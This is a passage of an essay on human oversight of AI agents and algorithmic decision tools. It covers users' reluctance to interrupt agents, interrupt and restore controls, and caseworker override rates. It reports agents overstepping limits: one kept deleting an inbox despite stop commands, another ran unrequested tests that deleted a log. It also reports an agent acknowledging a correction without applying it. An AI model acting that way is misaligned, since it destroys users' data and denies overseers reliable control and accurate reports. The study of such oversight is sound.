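*Sunk costs* are time, money or effort that a person has already spent and cannot get back. People often treat them as a reason to continue, although they are not one in themselves. Nielsen (2025), a usability specialist, argues in *Slow AI* that long AI runs make this mistake more likely. Nielsen imagines an agent that has been working for 20 hours with poor interim results. The user is reluctant to stop it because they want something in return for the time. Nielsen adds that users accept substandard work to avoid waiting another 20 hours.

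Only the first of these reasons is a sunk cost. A user who keeps a mediocre report to avoid waiting another 20 hours may be choosing sensibly, like the teacher who leaves the arrow alone. The two cases look the same to an observer, since people who have just waited a long time usually face another long wait if they try again.

The direct evidence for a sunk-cost effect on AI output is poor. Nielsen cites no data. Pyae's participants weighed an uncertain improvement against the time and credits another attempt would take, rather than those already spent. A proper test would give two groups the same flawed output, one after ten seconds and the other after ten minutes, and tell both that a new version would take five minutes. If the second group kept the flawed version more often, the time already spent waiting would be a likely cause. The researchers would also have to ask participants how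 good they thought the output was, because some may keep slow output because they believe the AI put more thought into it.

The votes on compar:IA offer a little indirect evidence against a strong sunk-cost effect. Answers that took longer than usual for their length did not win more often, and Chen and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. But visitors were waiting for chatbot answers, not 20-hour runs, and they had waited for both answers on the screen. Sunk costs may well matter after a day's run, but the prospect of another wait is enough to explain the behaviour in these studies.

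Nielsen's main remedy would help with either problem. Suppose the agent spent 15 hours collecting data and 5 hours analysing it badly. Another attempt takes 20 hours if the tool offers only "cancel and delete", but 5 if it keeps the data and shows the user that it has. Keeping the data leaves the user with less lost work to regret and a shorter wait.

### Making another attempt cheaper

A quick draft lets the user reject a bad result before waiting for the full version. Nielsen suggests an outline before the full text, or a rough low-resolution cut before the finished video. If the teacher's tool could make a one-minute sketch that always showed which way the arrow would point, the teacher would need two sketches and one full run on average, which would take 12 minutes instead of 20, about the same as repairing the arrow by hand. If the sketch revealed only half of the failures, the expected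 time would be 17 minutes. Drafts therefore help most when they show the kind of error the user cares about, since a rough cut might reveal a backward arrow but not a misspelled label.

Partial results can also let users correct an AI before it finishes. Nielsen once asked ChatGPT for ten thumbnail designs, which could take half an hour. The images arrived one at a time, and about halfway through it was obvious that ChatGPT kept using needles and threads, a useless idea for the purpose. Nielsen stopped it and asked for something else. If the tool had delivered all ten images at the end, Nielsen would have made the same correction a quarter of an hour later.

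Watching output arrive may also make people less critical of it. To save money, compar:IA sometimes showed a stored answer almost at once instead of having the model write a new one. Chen and colleagues compared 265 texts that had appeared both ways. The texts won 57% of their decisive votes when visitors watched them being written out and 29% when they appeared at once, and visitors more often called the instant versions superficial or incorrect. Since the words were identical, the display affected how many faults people thought they saw. The study can't establish which group judged more accurately, but designers should not assume that a preview has no effect on users' judgment.

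Progress displays help users judge whether to keep waiting. Marble gave so little feedback that some of Pyae's participants could not tell whether it was working or frozen, and they were unsure whether to refresh the page. Others missed the notice that their scene was ready. For runs of several hours, Nielsen wants short reports of what the AI has concluded so far, because a message like "Downloaded paper 245" shows that the AI is busy but not that it is doing anything useful.

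Qiao and colleagues also suggest using progress bars to influence how long a wait feels, since earlier research found that some animations make a bar seem faster. This could help an impatient user, but it would do harm if it kept someone waiting for a tool that was not worth the time. An honest estimate of the remaining wait seems safer, though their participants had exact figures and still often chose badly.

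Another option is to let people do something else while they wait. *CoQuest* (2023) describes a tool that helps researchers develop research questions. While it was generating, participants read earlier results, and seven of them started new questions before the previous ones were finished. They also used the time to think of more detailed feedback for the AI, which might raise the chance that the next attempt succeeds. After longer absences, however, people forget what they were doing. Nielsen reports returning to a finished research task after a day of other work and struggling to remember its purpose, which makes it hard to judge whether the result is right.

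The most direct remedy is to regenerate only the faulty part. Trinh, To and Le (2026), in *OmniScribble*, show why users want this. Their tool animates drawings of several objects. The AI first proposes which pen strokes belong to which object, and then how each object should move. After each proposal, the tool pauses at a *confirmation point*, where the user can accept the proposal, repair it by hand or ask for a new one.

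Eight people, mostly students, reached 32 of these confirmation points. They accepted 27 proposals immediately, repaired two by hand, and asked for a new version of the other three, two of which they then finished by hand. In interviews, participants said they preferred to repair small errors, such as a misplaced stroke, by hand, partly because a new version might overwrite parts that were already good. They asked the AI to try again when the problem was easy to describe but hard to draw, such as movement in the wrong direction. They also accepted some imperfect proposals because a better one was not worth the extra wait, so not all 27 acceptances indicate satisfaction.

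Trinh and colleagues conclude that slow generation pushes users towards making simple corrections by hand, while fast generation encourages them to experiment. This fits the retry calculation, but it comes from interviews with eight people, and the researchers did not vary the speed. Correcting by hand is not necessarily bad, because someone who can fix a stroke in seconds knows what the result will be and keeps everything else. Slow generation is a bigger problem for people who lack the skill or tools to make repairs by hand, because they can only wait again or accept the flaw.

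OmniScribble does not let users lock the good parts and regenerate the rest, a feature Trinh and colleagues leave for future work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built something close to this in *SketchDynamics*. Their tool turns a rough storyboard into a short explanatory animation by having an AI model write its code. In early versions, any change to the storyboard meant regenerating the whole video, and people who wanted to adjust one movement sometimes got a completely different animation. In the final version, the user picks a frame and draws on it or types a short instruction, and the model rewrites only the relevant code.

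Eight people used the final version to make 12 videos and made 55 refinements in total. For 10 of the 12 videos, they said the rest of the video had stayed stable. Seven of the eight reported a stronger sense of control than in the earlier stages of the study, an odd comparison since none of them had taken part in those stages. The researchers also told everyone to make at least one refinement, so the study does not show how often people would refine a video without being told to. The stability of the untouched parts is better evidence, because regenerating the whole video risks changing them.

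If the tool could regenerate the arrow's scene alone in two minutes, with the same even odds of success, the teacher's expected wait would be four minutes. The other five scenes would stay the same, and correcting the arrow would take less time than explaining the error to the class. This works only if the fault is confined to one place and the user can point to it. Two participants in the *SketchDynamics* study asked for broader changes, such as making the animation "look more natural", and the tool failed to interpret their requests.

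## Reluctance to stop a process that is running

An agent is often easiest to correct while it is still working, because there is less to repair. But people who can see that it is going wrong often let it finish.

### Developers who watched and waited

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using the agent in the code editor Cursor in early 2025. They worked on 33 real issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, in open-source projects they had contributed to. Only three had used Cursor before, and the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which current models have long surpassed.

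The developers watched the agent work live for 84% of their 269 prompts, so inattention cannot explain much of why they rarely intervened. They stopped the agent in only 11% of prompts, slightly more often than Claude Code users do, and rejected its code changes 10% of the time. They returned to a restore point in 15% of the issues, although the researchers had mentioned this feature during the warm-up. Instead, they usually kept going with imperfect work, and in about half of their prompts for code changes they asked the agent to improve something it had already written.

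One developer saw that the agent's tests were taking a long time and knew from experience with the project that they were failing. The developer could have stopped the agent and told it so, but instead worked on the problem by hand until the agent found the failure.

Continuing with flawed work may have been reasonable. Participants sent an average of 10.3 prompts on issues they solved and 7.1 on those they didn't, and they solved only 30% of the issues where they never asked for an improvement. But the study can't show whether they would have done better by stopping sooner and starting again. One participant thought starting again was sometimes wiser, because repeated requests for fixes can take the user further in the wrong direction. The researchers had also asked everyone to use the AI for all their tasks, which may have made them more patient with it than usual.

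### When people do stop an agent

Participants stopped the agent in 39% of responses in which it took more than three actions, compared with 9% of those with three or fewer. One participant was uncomfortable when the agent made edits they could not track, and another complained that it "took over" and left a mess.

The 39% figure rests on few cases. The overall rate of 11% implies that only about 7% of responses had more than three actions, which means roughly 7 stops in 18 responses. Most of the stops, about 23 of 30, must have happened during responses with three or fewer actions.

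Longer responses also give users more opportunities to stop the agent. If every action had the same 4.6% chance of making the user stop it, users would stop 9% of two-action responses and 38% of ten-action responses, without being any more worried by the tenth action than by the first. On the other hand, stopping an agent shortens its response, so some of the short responses might have been long if the user had waited.

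Kumar and colleagues also found that participants were nearly three times as likely to stop the agent when its response included terminal commands (61% against 21%). The size of the difference is doubtful, because both figures are well above the overall rate of 11% and so cannot both be shares of all responses. The direction still makes sense, because Cursor can undo a code edit, but a command may change the project permanently. In one session, the agent ran tests nobody had requested, and they deleted the log the developer was reading.

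Users of web agents also seem to step in sooner when they cannot undo a mistake. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, some participants stopped the agent before anything had gone wrong, particularly in tasks they had to repeat because of earlier errors.

### Possible reasons for waiting

Some people may wait because they hope the agent will correct itself. The developer with the failing tests is the clearest example, although the study does not record what the developer was thinking. This hope can be reasonable, since coding agents read error messages and often fix their own mistakes. Researchers could test this explanation more directly by giving people agents with different records of self-correction and measuring whether they wait longer for the more reliable ones.

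There is also some direct evidence that people fear leaving work half-finished. Another of the Cursor users saw that the agent was on the wrong path and no longer helping, but said "I am scared it will break something" and waited for it to finish. Kumar and colleagues discuss this remark alongside the problems of editing code while an agent is working, so the developer may have been afraid of interfering rather than of pressing stop. A similar fear of derailing the agent held back some Manus users interviewed by Shome and colleagues.

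This fear has some basis. If an agent is renaming a function in 30 files and the user stops it after 15, the program may not run until someone changes the rest. But letting the agent continue is also risky. The developer who was scared of breaking something had to abandon an issue because the agent had corrupted the coding environment with a long series of commands.

*Omission bias* is the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing over equal or smaller harm caused by acting. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), the psychologists Ritov and Baron asked people about an imaginary vaccine that could kill some children. Many would not give it to a child even if it killed fewer children than the disease. A user might similarly feel responsible if stopping an agent breaks a file, but blame the agent if letting it run breaks the file.

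This explanation is plausible, but there is no good direct evidence for it with AI tools. Low stopping rates are not enough to establish it, because hope, fear or convenience could also explain them. Approval requests provide weak evidence against a general reluctance to act, because users have to click to let the agent continue, and they do so 97% of the time. To test for omission bias, researchers could plant the same errors in two versions of an agent and draw attention to them at the same moments. One version would continue unless the user pressed "stop", and the other would wait until the user pressed "continue". If users of the first version let through more of the errors they noticed, omission bias would be a likely cause.

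Politeness towards machines has more experimental support, though not from studies of coding agents. Nass, Moon and Carney, in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), found that people rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when they gave the rating elsewhere.

People can also be reluctant to switch off robots. In Bartneck and colleagues' *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007), participants played a game with a robot and then had to turn it off while it begged to stay on. They hesitated for about 35 seconds if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, but only about 12 seconds if it had been neither. Horstmann and colleagues (2018) let participants choose whether to switch off Nao, a small humanoid robot. Everyone switched it off when it made no objection, but 13 of 43 people left it on when it pleaded with them not to switch it off.

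These robots had faces and objected aloud, whereas a coding agent usually appears as scrolling text and does not plead. Developers also readily criticise coding agents, as the frequent pushback in Baumann and colleagues' logs shows. Politeness is therefore unlikely to be the main reason developers let agents run, although it could matter more for an assistant with a voice and a personality.

Users may also be unsure what they will lose by stopping. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Agent can't be interrupted for key information during thought process*, describes pressing Stop to add a missing fact, after which the agent continued and ignored the new message. In another, *Restore checkpoint after having stopped a message before the diff generates*, a user stopped the agent before it had changed anything and restored a checkpoint, and Cursor then filled the file with unwanted edits. Someone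 who has lost work this way has a good reason to wait next time, though two bug reports do not show how common such faults were or how many people hesitate because of them.

### What happens when a user interrupts

An agent works in a loop. A language model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. If the user interrupts while the model is writing, the software can stop the model. Interrupting an action is more complicated, because the action may already have changed something.

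| What the user does | The action in progress | The rest of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels | Stops, if the software can stop it | Does not happen |
| Pauses | Stops or finishes, depending on the tool | Waits for the user |
| Steers | Usually finishes | Continues with the new instructions |
| Queues a message | Finishes | Finishes as planned, before the agent turns to the message |

None of these controls reverses what the agent has already done. A user who cancels halfway through a set of file edits keeps the edits made so far unless they undo them.

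When a user stops an agent, its partial output may or may not be kept. In AgentScope, Alibaba's toolkit for building agents, the software cancels the current step but can keep the unfinished text and partial results in the agent's memory, with a note that the user interrupted. According to Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) in *AgentScope 1.0*, this lets the agent take the interruption into account when it decides whether to resume or change course. If the software discards this record, the user may refer to work that is no longer available to the model.

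The names of the controls are confusing because companies use them differently. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* explains that a queued message to its Copilot agent waits until the whole turn ends, while a steering message goes in before the model's next step. Claude Code also "queues" messages, but according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the agent receives them as soon as its current actions finish, within the same turn, which GitHub would call steering. Vaughan's *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI* (2026) explains that in the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex, Enter steers and Tab queues. A user of the Codex app wrote in *A practical Codex app Steer workflow* that they had expected steering to change the current response, but it behaved like a queue.

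*Steering queue* shows that timing affects whether a user can stop an action in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Suppose the agent has started emailing three suppliers when the user types "don't contact the suppliers yet". If the agent sends the emails one at a time, the email in progress goes out and OpenClaw skips the other two. If it sends them in parallel, all three go out. Even a message that arrives just before the first email may be too late, because OpenClaw starts the first action in a set without checking for new messages.

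OpenClaw also warns that asking the agent in ordinary words to stop does not confirm that it has stopped. A separate stop command cancels the run and reports whether the cancellation worked. The distinction matters in an emergency. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a Gmail inbox in bulk and did not halt after repeated stop commands.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that stopping does not depend on the model reading and obeying a message. It also recommends a range of responses, from slowing or pausing an agent to shutting it down completely. Whoever controls the agent's environment should be responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects.

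Even a message that reaches the agent may not take effect immediately. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes a feature that developers can build into their own products, but only with the GPT-6 family of models. The system reports a message as "accepted" when it has only been queued, so an app that displays "accepted" as if it meant "done" would mislead its users. Steering does not undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. If the agent is waiting for an approval, the new instruction waits too.

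Claude Code has a shortcut for sending queued messages immediately, but it often moves a running command to the background, where the command keeps running while the agent reads the message. This is convenient for a slow test but dangerous if the user wanted to stop the command. Pressing Escape interrupts the turn.

Research agents are usually safer to interrupt because they mostly read. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* says users can edit the research plan beforehand, follow progress, and interrupt at any time to change the focus or the sources. The tool can read from connected apps but does not write to them during research, so an interruption will not leave a half-changed file there. The user might still lose time. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes an "Update" button, introduced partly for this reason, that let people add missing details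 to long GPT-5 Pro or Deep Research runs without restarting them.

### Whether agents can use an interruption

Interrupting an agent is worthwhile only if it then does what the user wants. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on realistic websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. The agent started with a request that was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. About 60% of the way through its expected run, it received a message that added a requirement, revised the request or retracted part of it.

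Without the message, the agents rarely achieved what the user finally wanted. The following results are for added requirements.

| Model | Solved without the message | Solved with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% |

For revisions, Opus 4.5 rose from 2% to 54%. Retractions made less difference, because the agents could often find the right answer despite the unnecessary detail. In those cases, the message mainly helped the agents finish sooner.

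The agents made most of their progress within about ten actions of the message. When they succeeded both with and without an added requirement, the interruption added few or no actions, which suggests that they were using their earlier work instead of starting again. Interruptions turned a success into a failure in only one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model. The fear of disrupting an agent's work therefore seems exaggerated for messages like these, which were all relevant and correct.

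The best agent still failed 45% of the tasks with an added requirement. The interruption may not have caused these failures, because the comparison runs never received the complete request and so do not measure how hard the tasks were without an interruption. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

One failure in the study would be hard for a user to detect. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a different starting point. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route before answering. An agent can acknowledge a correction without applying it, so users need to check the affected result as well as the reply.

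Zou and colleagues also tried sending several messages in a row. Opus 4.5 solved 21% of tasks after one message, 36% after two and 42% after three. Some improvement was expected, because each message gave the agent information it needed. DeepSeek, however, stayed at about 21% after the third message, perhaps because new information interfered with what it had already received.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) examined interruptions made while a model was reasoning, before it had answered. The researchers gave models maths and programming problems, cut off their reasoning partway through, and inserted a correction or a request to hurry. They mainly tested models whose weights anyone can download, because the companies behind closed models did not offer a way to intervene during reasoning.

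Late corrections reduced accuracy by up to 60%. In many of the failures, the model's reasoning contained doubts about the correction, and the model then continued with the original problem. Wu and colleagues call this "self-doubt" and attribute to it about 80% of the errors made when the correction came 30% of the way through. They added a short statement, worded as the model's own thought, that the user had verified the correction. This removed the loss of accuracy on two easier sets of maths problems, but only part of it on harder maths and programming.

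When asked to hurry on hard tasks, some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. When the researchers forced a model to stop reasoning early, it sometimes continued reasoning inside its answer, which could make the answer ten times as long. A user who interrupts to get a quick answer may therefore get a bad one or wait longer than expected.

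Correcting the model midway still usually took less computation than starting again. With the added statement, one model's reasoning on programming problems never exceeded 110% of its original length, even after late corrections. The results come from single questions and mostly from small models, so losses in current agents may differ in size.

### Steering, pausing and undoing as remedies

Steering addresses the fear of losing work because the agent keeps what it has done. In the earlier example, stopping the agent was worthwhile only if the spreadsheet owner thought a mistake was at least 36% likely. If the owner could instead send a message that took one minute to write, did no harm if the agent was right, and prevented half of the 40-minute loss if it was wrong, the threshold would fall to 5%. If the message arrived late and prevented only a quarter of the loss, and the agent applied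 it correctly just 55% of the time, the threshold would be 1 / (0.55 × 0.25 × 40), or about 18%. The owner thought a mistake was 30% likely, so sending the message would still be worthwhile.

These invented numbers leave out the risk that the owner will assume the message worked, and the harm that a needless message can do. GitHub warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse. It recommends steering for corrections, and suggests stopping and starting afresh when the direction needs to change significantly. Steering is also a poor choice when the damage comes from an action already running, since most tools let that action finish.

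Pausing gives the user time to look before deciding what to do. Herrmann describes stopping and resuming as the simplest kind of intervention. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) names two web agents, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, that let users pause a run. Replit's coding agent also has a Pause button. Replit says it stops the current work so that the user can send a message ahead of any in the queue.

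A pause button should help people who are unsure whether the agent is making a mistake, because they can check without abandoning the run. There is little evidence yet on whether people intervene more often when they have one. The interface also needs to show what the button pauses, because a command the agent has already started may keep deleting files while the user investigates.

Restore points reduce the harm from a wrong decision, whether the user stopped too soon or waited too long. They may also lead people to stop agents less often, since letting a run finish is less risky when the user can undo it. That is reasonable as long as the restore point covers everything the agent might damage. Claude Code's restore points do not, and Anthropic lists several kinds of change that the tool's rewind function may leave in place.

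| Change | Does rewinding undo it? |
|---|---|
| Edits the main agent makes with its file-editing tools | Yes, except in certain linked files |
| Changes to files made by shell commands | No |
| Edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) | Usually not |
| The user's own edits outside Claude Code | Usually not |

A user who sees the message "restore code" could easily expect it to restore more than it does. Rewinding restores only files and the conversation, so it cannot recall an email or reverse a payment. Anthropic advises using version control, software that keeps a permanent history of a project, alongside restore points. The rewind feature keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent restore points in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last snapshot.

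Cursor has had similar gaps. According to a reply in the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, cloud and background agents have no restore button, and local agents show it only after generation has finished. A user who wants to stop a local agent and go back must therefore stop it before the restore button appears. *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a user's report on a test version from March 2026, describes a restore that left some changes in place after subagents had worked on the files.

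Restore points can also be too far apart. Claude Code saves one before each user prompt. If one prompt starts an hour of work and the agent makes a mistake after 50 minutes, going back to the saved state removes 50 minutes of good work along with the mistake. Many users would rather ask the agent to fix the mistake.

Shorter assignments reduce this loss and give the agent natural places to stop. In the Cursor study, developers who split an issue into smaller tasks solved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once. The developers chose their own approach, so the difference may partly reflect the people or the issues. Those who split issues also used more prompts, 11 per issue instead of 7, and had to work out the steps themselves, but they could review each piece before the agent built on it, without interrupting a run.

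## Responsibility, time pressure and permission to disagree

Someone who stops an agent on their own computer rarely has to explain why. An employee who overrides a system their employer chose may have to write a justification, wait for a manager's signature and fall behind on the day's cases. If the decision goes badly, the employee may also have to defend it.

### What it costs a worker to disagree

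A benefits office might use software to recommend who should get a training course. Caseworkers can accept a recommendation with one click, but to override it they have to write a reason and get a supervisor to sign it, while still finishing the usual number of cases by the end of the day. They also risk more blame for overriding, because they can say the system made a bad recommendation, but a bad override is their own mistake.

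Suppose, using invented numbers, that the paperwork gives the caseworker 5 points of trouble, a wrong override brings 60 points of blame, and following a wrong recommendation brings 20.

| Cost to the caseworker | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the system | 0 | 20 |
| Overrides the system | 65 | 5 |

A caseworker who thinks there is a 70% chance that the system is wrong can expect to lose 0.7 × 20 = 14 points by following it and 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 5 = 23 by overriding it, so following is safer for the caseworker. By the same calculation as in the spreadsheet example, overriding is safer only when the chance of error is above 65/80, or about 81%. An applicant who would suffer equally from either mistake would want an override whenever that chance is above 50%.

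Abolishing the paperwork would lower the caseworker's threshold only to 75%, because the risk of blame is the larger deterrent. Near the end of a busy day, the same paperwork might mean missing a target. If it then counted as a 15-point penalty, the threshold would be 94%. If mistakes made by following the system were discovered only a quarter as often, the expected penalty for them would fall from 20 points to 5, and even a caseworker who was certain of an error would gain nothing by correcting it.

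The table leaves out conscience. Many caseworkers would accept some trouble to get an applicant the right help, but an office that relies on this is asking its staff to bear the burden of its corrections.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

In 2014, Poland introduced a scoring system in its almost 350 job centres. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes how a computer used 24 pieces of information to place each unemployed person in one of three profiles. The job centre collected eight of the 24 at registration, including age, gender and disability, and the rest in an interview. The interview questions sounded open, but the clerk had to record the answers by choosing from lists, such as the 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work.

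The profile determined what help a person could apply for. The first profile, for people likely to find work quickly, contained 2% to 5% of the unemployed. The second contained about two thirds and received the most resources. The third contained around 30%. These people had serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. Someone the computer wrongly put in the third profile could therefore lose a chance of support.

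Clerks could override the computer's result but did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics that AlgorithmWatch cites without naming their source. The rate may have been different in later years.

Clerks rarely overrode the profiles, even though they did not seem to think the profiles were nearly always right. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each result in detail, and they feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

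*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) draws on interviews, documents and statistics to examine why clerks who were critical of the algorithm still hesitated to correct it. The study found that their reluctance depended on context. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) sorts the influences on clerks' oversight into four types: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The known facts about the Polish system fit these types roughly as follows.

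The *policy* was ambiguous. The ministry presented the profile as advice and left the final say to staff, but it also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions, and every override made them less uniform. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also discuss electronic surveillance as a policy factor. A clerk who expects someone to look at recorded overrides has a reason not to make them.

The *organisation* mattered because local managers interpreted the policy for their staff and working conditions limited what clerks could do. In many offices the computer in effect made the decision, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. *Professionalism* includes how far clerks saw the decision as their own responsibility, which varied between individuals. The *technology* limited clerks to a list of answers. If a clerk learned something important that none of the answers covered,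 the clerk could not enter it and could act on it openly only by refusing the computer's result.

Some clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it. They could do this during the interview by recording a different obstacle to work, which might change the score without counting as an override. Clerks may therefore have had more influence than the 1% figure suggests. But quiet corrections do not show the ministry where its scoring goes wrong, and whether a person benefits depends on which clerk they meet.

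The law gave unemployed people no right to learn how the computer had assessed them, to challenge its result or to demand human intervention. Many complained through administrative law anyway, but these limits still made clerks who accepted a wrong profile less likely to hear about it. In that situation, the caseworker in the table gains nothing by overriding the profile.

In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system could use. The government then decided to scrap profiling by December 2019.

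Unlike today's generative tools, this system applied a fixed set of points to a fixed set of answers and produced one of three labels, which the clerk could only accept or refuse. A caseworker who uses a language model to draft an assessment can rewrite one paragraph and keep the rest, usually without anyone recording a disagreement. The model's mistakes are also more varied and may be hidden in fluent text. The 1% override rate is therefore not a sound estimate for such tools, but lack of time and fear of a supervisor could affect their users in much the same way.

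### Workers who do override

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagreed with their statistical tool much more often. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 the tool has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If it scores a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it flags the report, and staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

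A technical fault caused the tool to display many wrong scores, though most were close to the correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, uses this fault as a researcher would use seeded errors, to test whether workers followed the tool when it was wrong. The paper covers 10,946 reports from after the tool's introduction. The tool should have flagged 2,849 of them but failed to flag 1,958 of those. Of the reports that should have been flagged, workers sent about 77% for investigation, whether or not the flag appeared.

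This may not mean that workers spotted the missing flags, because most of these reports still had fairly high scores. Better evidence comes from reports whose displayed scores were too low. Workers investigated these more often than reports with the same true score and no display error, and the investigations more often led the county to offer services or reopen an old case. The workers seem to have noticed signs of danger that the displayed score did not reflect. But the fault did not affect reports at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

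Requiring a supervisor's sign-off may have led workers to investigate too often. The tool wrongly flagged 41 reports, and workers appeared more likely to investigate these than similar reports without a flag, although the investigations less often led to services. With so few cases, Fogliato and colleagues treat this only as a hint that the flag encouraged unnecessary investigations. The pattern is consistent with the payoff table, since workers needed approval to dismiss a flagged report but not to investigate it.

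Human discretion also reduced some disparities. Workers sent 62% of reports involving Black children for investigation and 53% of other reports, a gap of 9 percentage points, the same as before the county adopted the tool. If the county had used the tool alone to select the same number of reports, the gap would have been 15 points. The gap was smaller because workers considered things other than the score, not because they overrode the tool more readily for one group.

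Judges also use their freedom to disagree. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that estimate, for example, whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw one such tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Other studies also found frequent overrides, and the review found no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. In one US state, the recommendations influenced judges less over time.

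A judge who follows a recommendation may have reached the same conclusion independently, so the 70% figure does not measure the tool's influence. In the trial, judges with and without the tool made errors about reoffending at about the same rate. The judges clearly kept their independence, but this may not have improved their decisions.

### When an override improves the outcome

The Swedish employment service uses an algorithm to recommend whether jobseekers should look for work independently or join a support programme, but caseworkers make the final decision. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) analysed 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. The service assigned jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random, so Rambjer could compare caseworkers who often departed from the algorithm's recommendations with those who rarely did.

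The average caseworker deviated from the algorithm in 13.5% of cases. Compared with never deviating, this lowered the share of jobseekers who found full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points, but after 12 months there was no statistically reliable difference. Rambjer also found that only a fifth of caseworkers were better than the algorithm at identifying people who would find a job without help. The algorithm was not very good at this either, as the service put its accuracy at 68%, compared with 57% for random classification.

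Some kinds of override worked much better than others. Caseworkers who rejected a recommendation for job-search assistance had to record a reason, usually in their own words. Rambjer took the people whom caseworkers then left to search alone and compared their employment rates with the 55.6% expected if caseworkers had chosen at random.

| Caseworker's reason for leaving the person to search alone | Number of people | Employment rate compared with random choice |
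|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| The jobseeker declined the assistance | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

Caseworkers did best when they had learned a specific fact that the algorithm lacked, such as the person having a job that started next month. Their general judgement of a person's prospects was also useful, but less so. People who declined assistance did badly, but they might have done just as badly in a programme they did not want, so this does not prove that the caseworkers were wrong to let them decline.

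The caseworkers may also have had aims that employment figures do not measure. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16% of immigrants but only 7% of people born in Sweden, a bigger difference than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers assigned programmes to 15% of immigrants and 13% of people born in Sweden. By Rambjer's measure this was fairer to the Swedish-born group, but that group's employment fell as caseworkers deviated more from the algorithm's recommendations.

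Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe similar evidence from a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges gave weight to aggravating circumstances and violent charges, which the algorithm did not use. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. Overrides are therefore more likely to help when workers have relevant information that the system lacks and know how much weight to give it.

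### Why Poland was different

Formal hurdles alone cannot explain why Polish clerks overrode so rarely.

| Where | How often people departed from the system | What this required |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Just under 1% | Refusing the result, with possible trouble from supervisors |
| Allegheny County | About 23% of reports that deserved a flag | A supervisor's approval, if the flag appeared |
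| Swedish employment service | 13.5% on average | For some changes, a written reason or a committee's approval |
| US judges in one trial | About 30% | The judge's own decision |

The override rates are not strictly comparable, because the systems recommended different things and the right number of overrides depends on how often each was wrong. But needing a supervisor's approval did not stop hotline staff from dismissing nearly a quarter of the most serious reports. Asking may be little trouble where supervisors readily approve sensible requests. Polish clerks feared that a supervisor would hold the override against them later, which differs from having to ask beforehand.

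The hotline staff also had good information that did not come from the tool. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues think that this information, the staff's earlier experience and the time they had to inspect records may all have helped, but they could not separate the effects. Polish clerks also interviewed the person concerned, but had little time to act on what they learned.

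The risk of blame probably differed too. If a child comes to harm after a hotline worker dismisses a report, a low score may be a weak defence, so the worker has a strong reason to consider more than the score. A Polish clerk who accepted a wrong profile caused less visible harm. Judges are used to making decisions in their own name, and no line manager can tell them how to rule.

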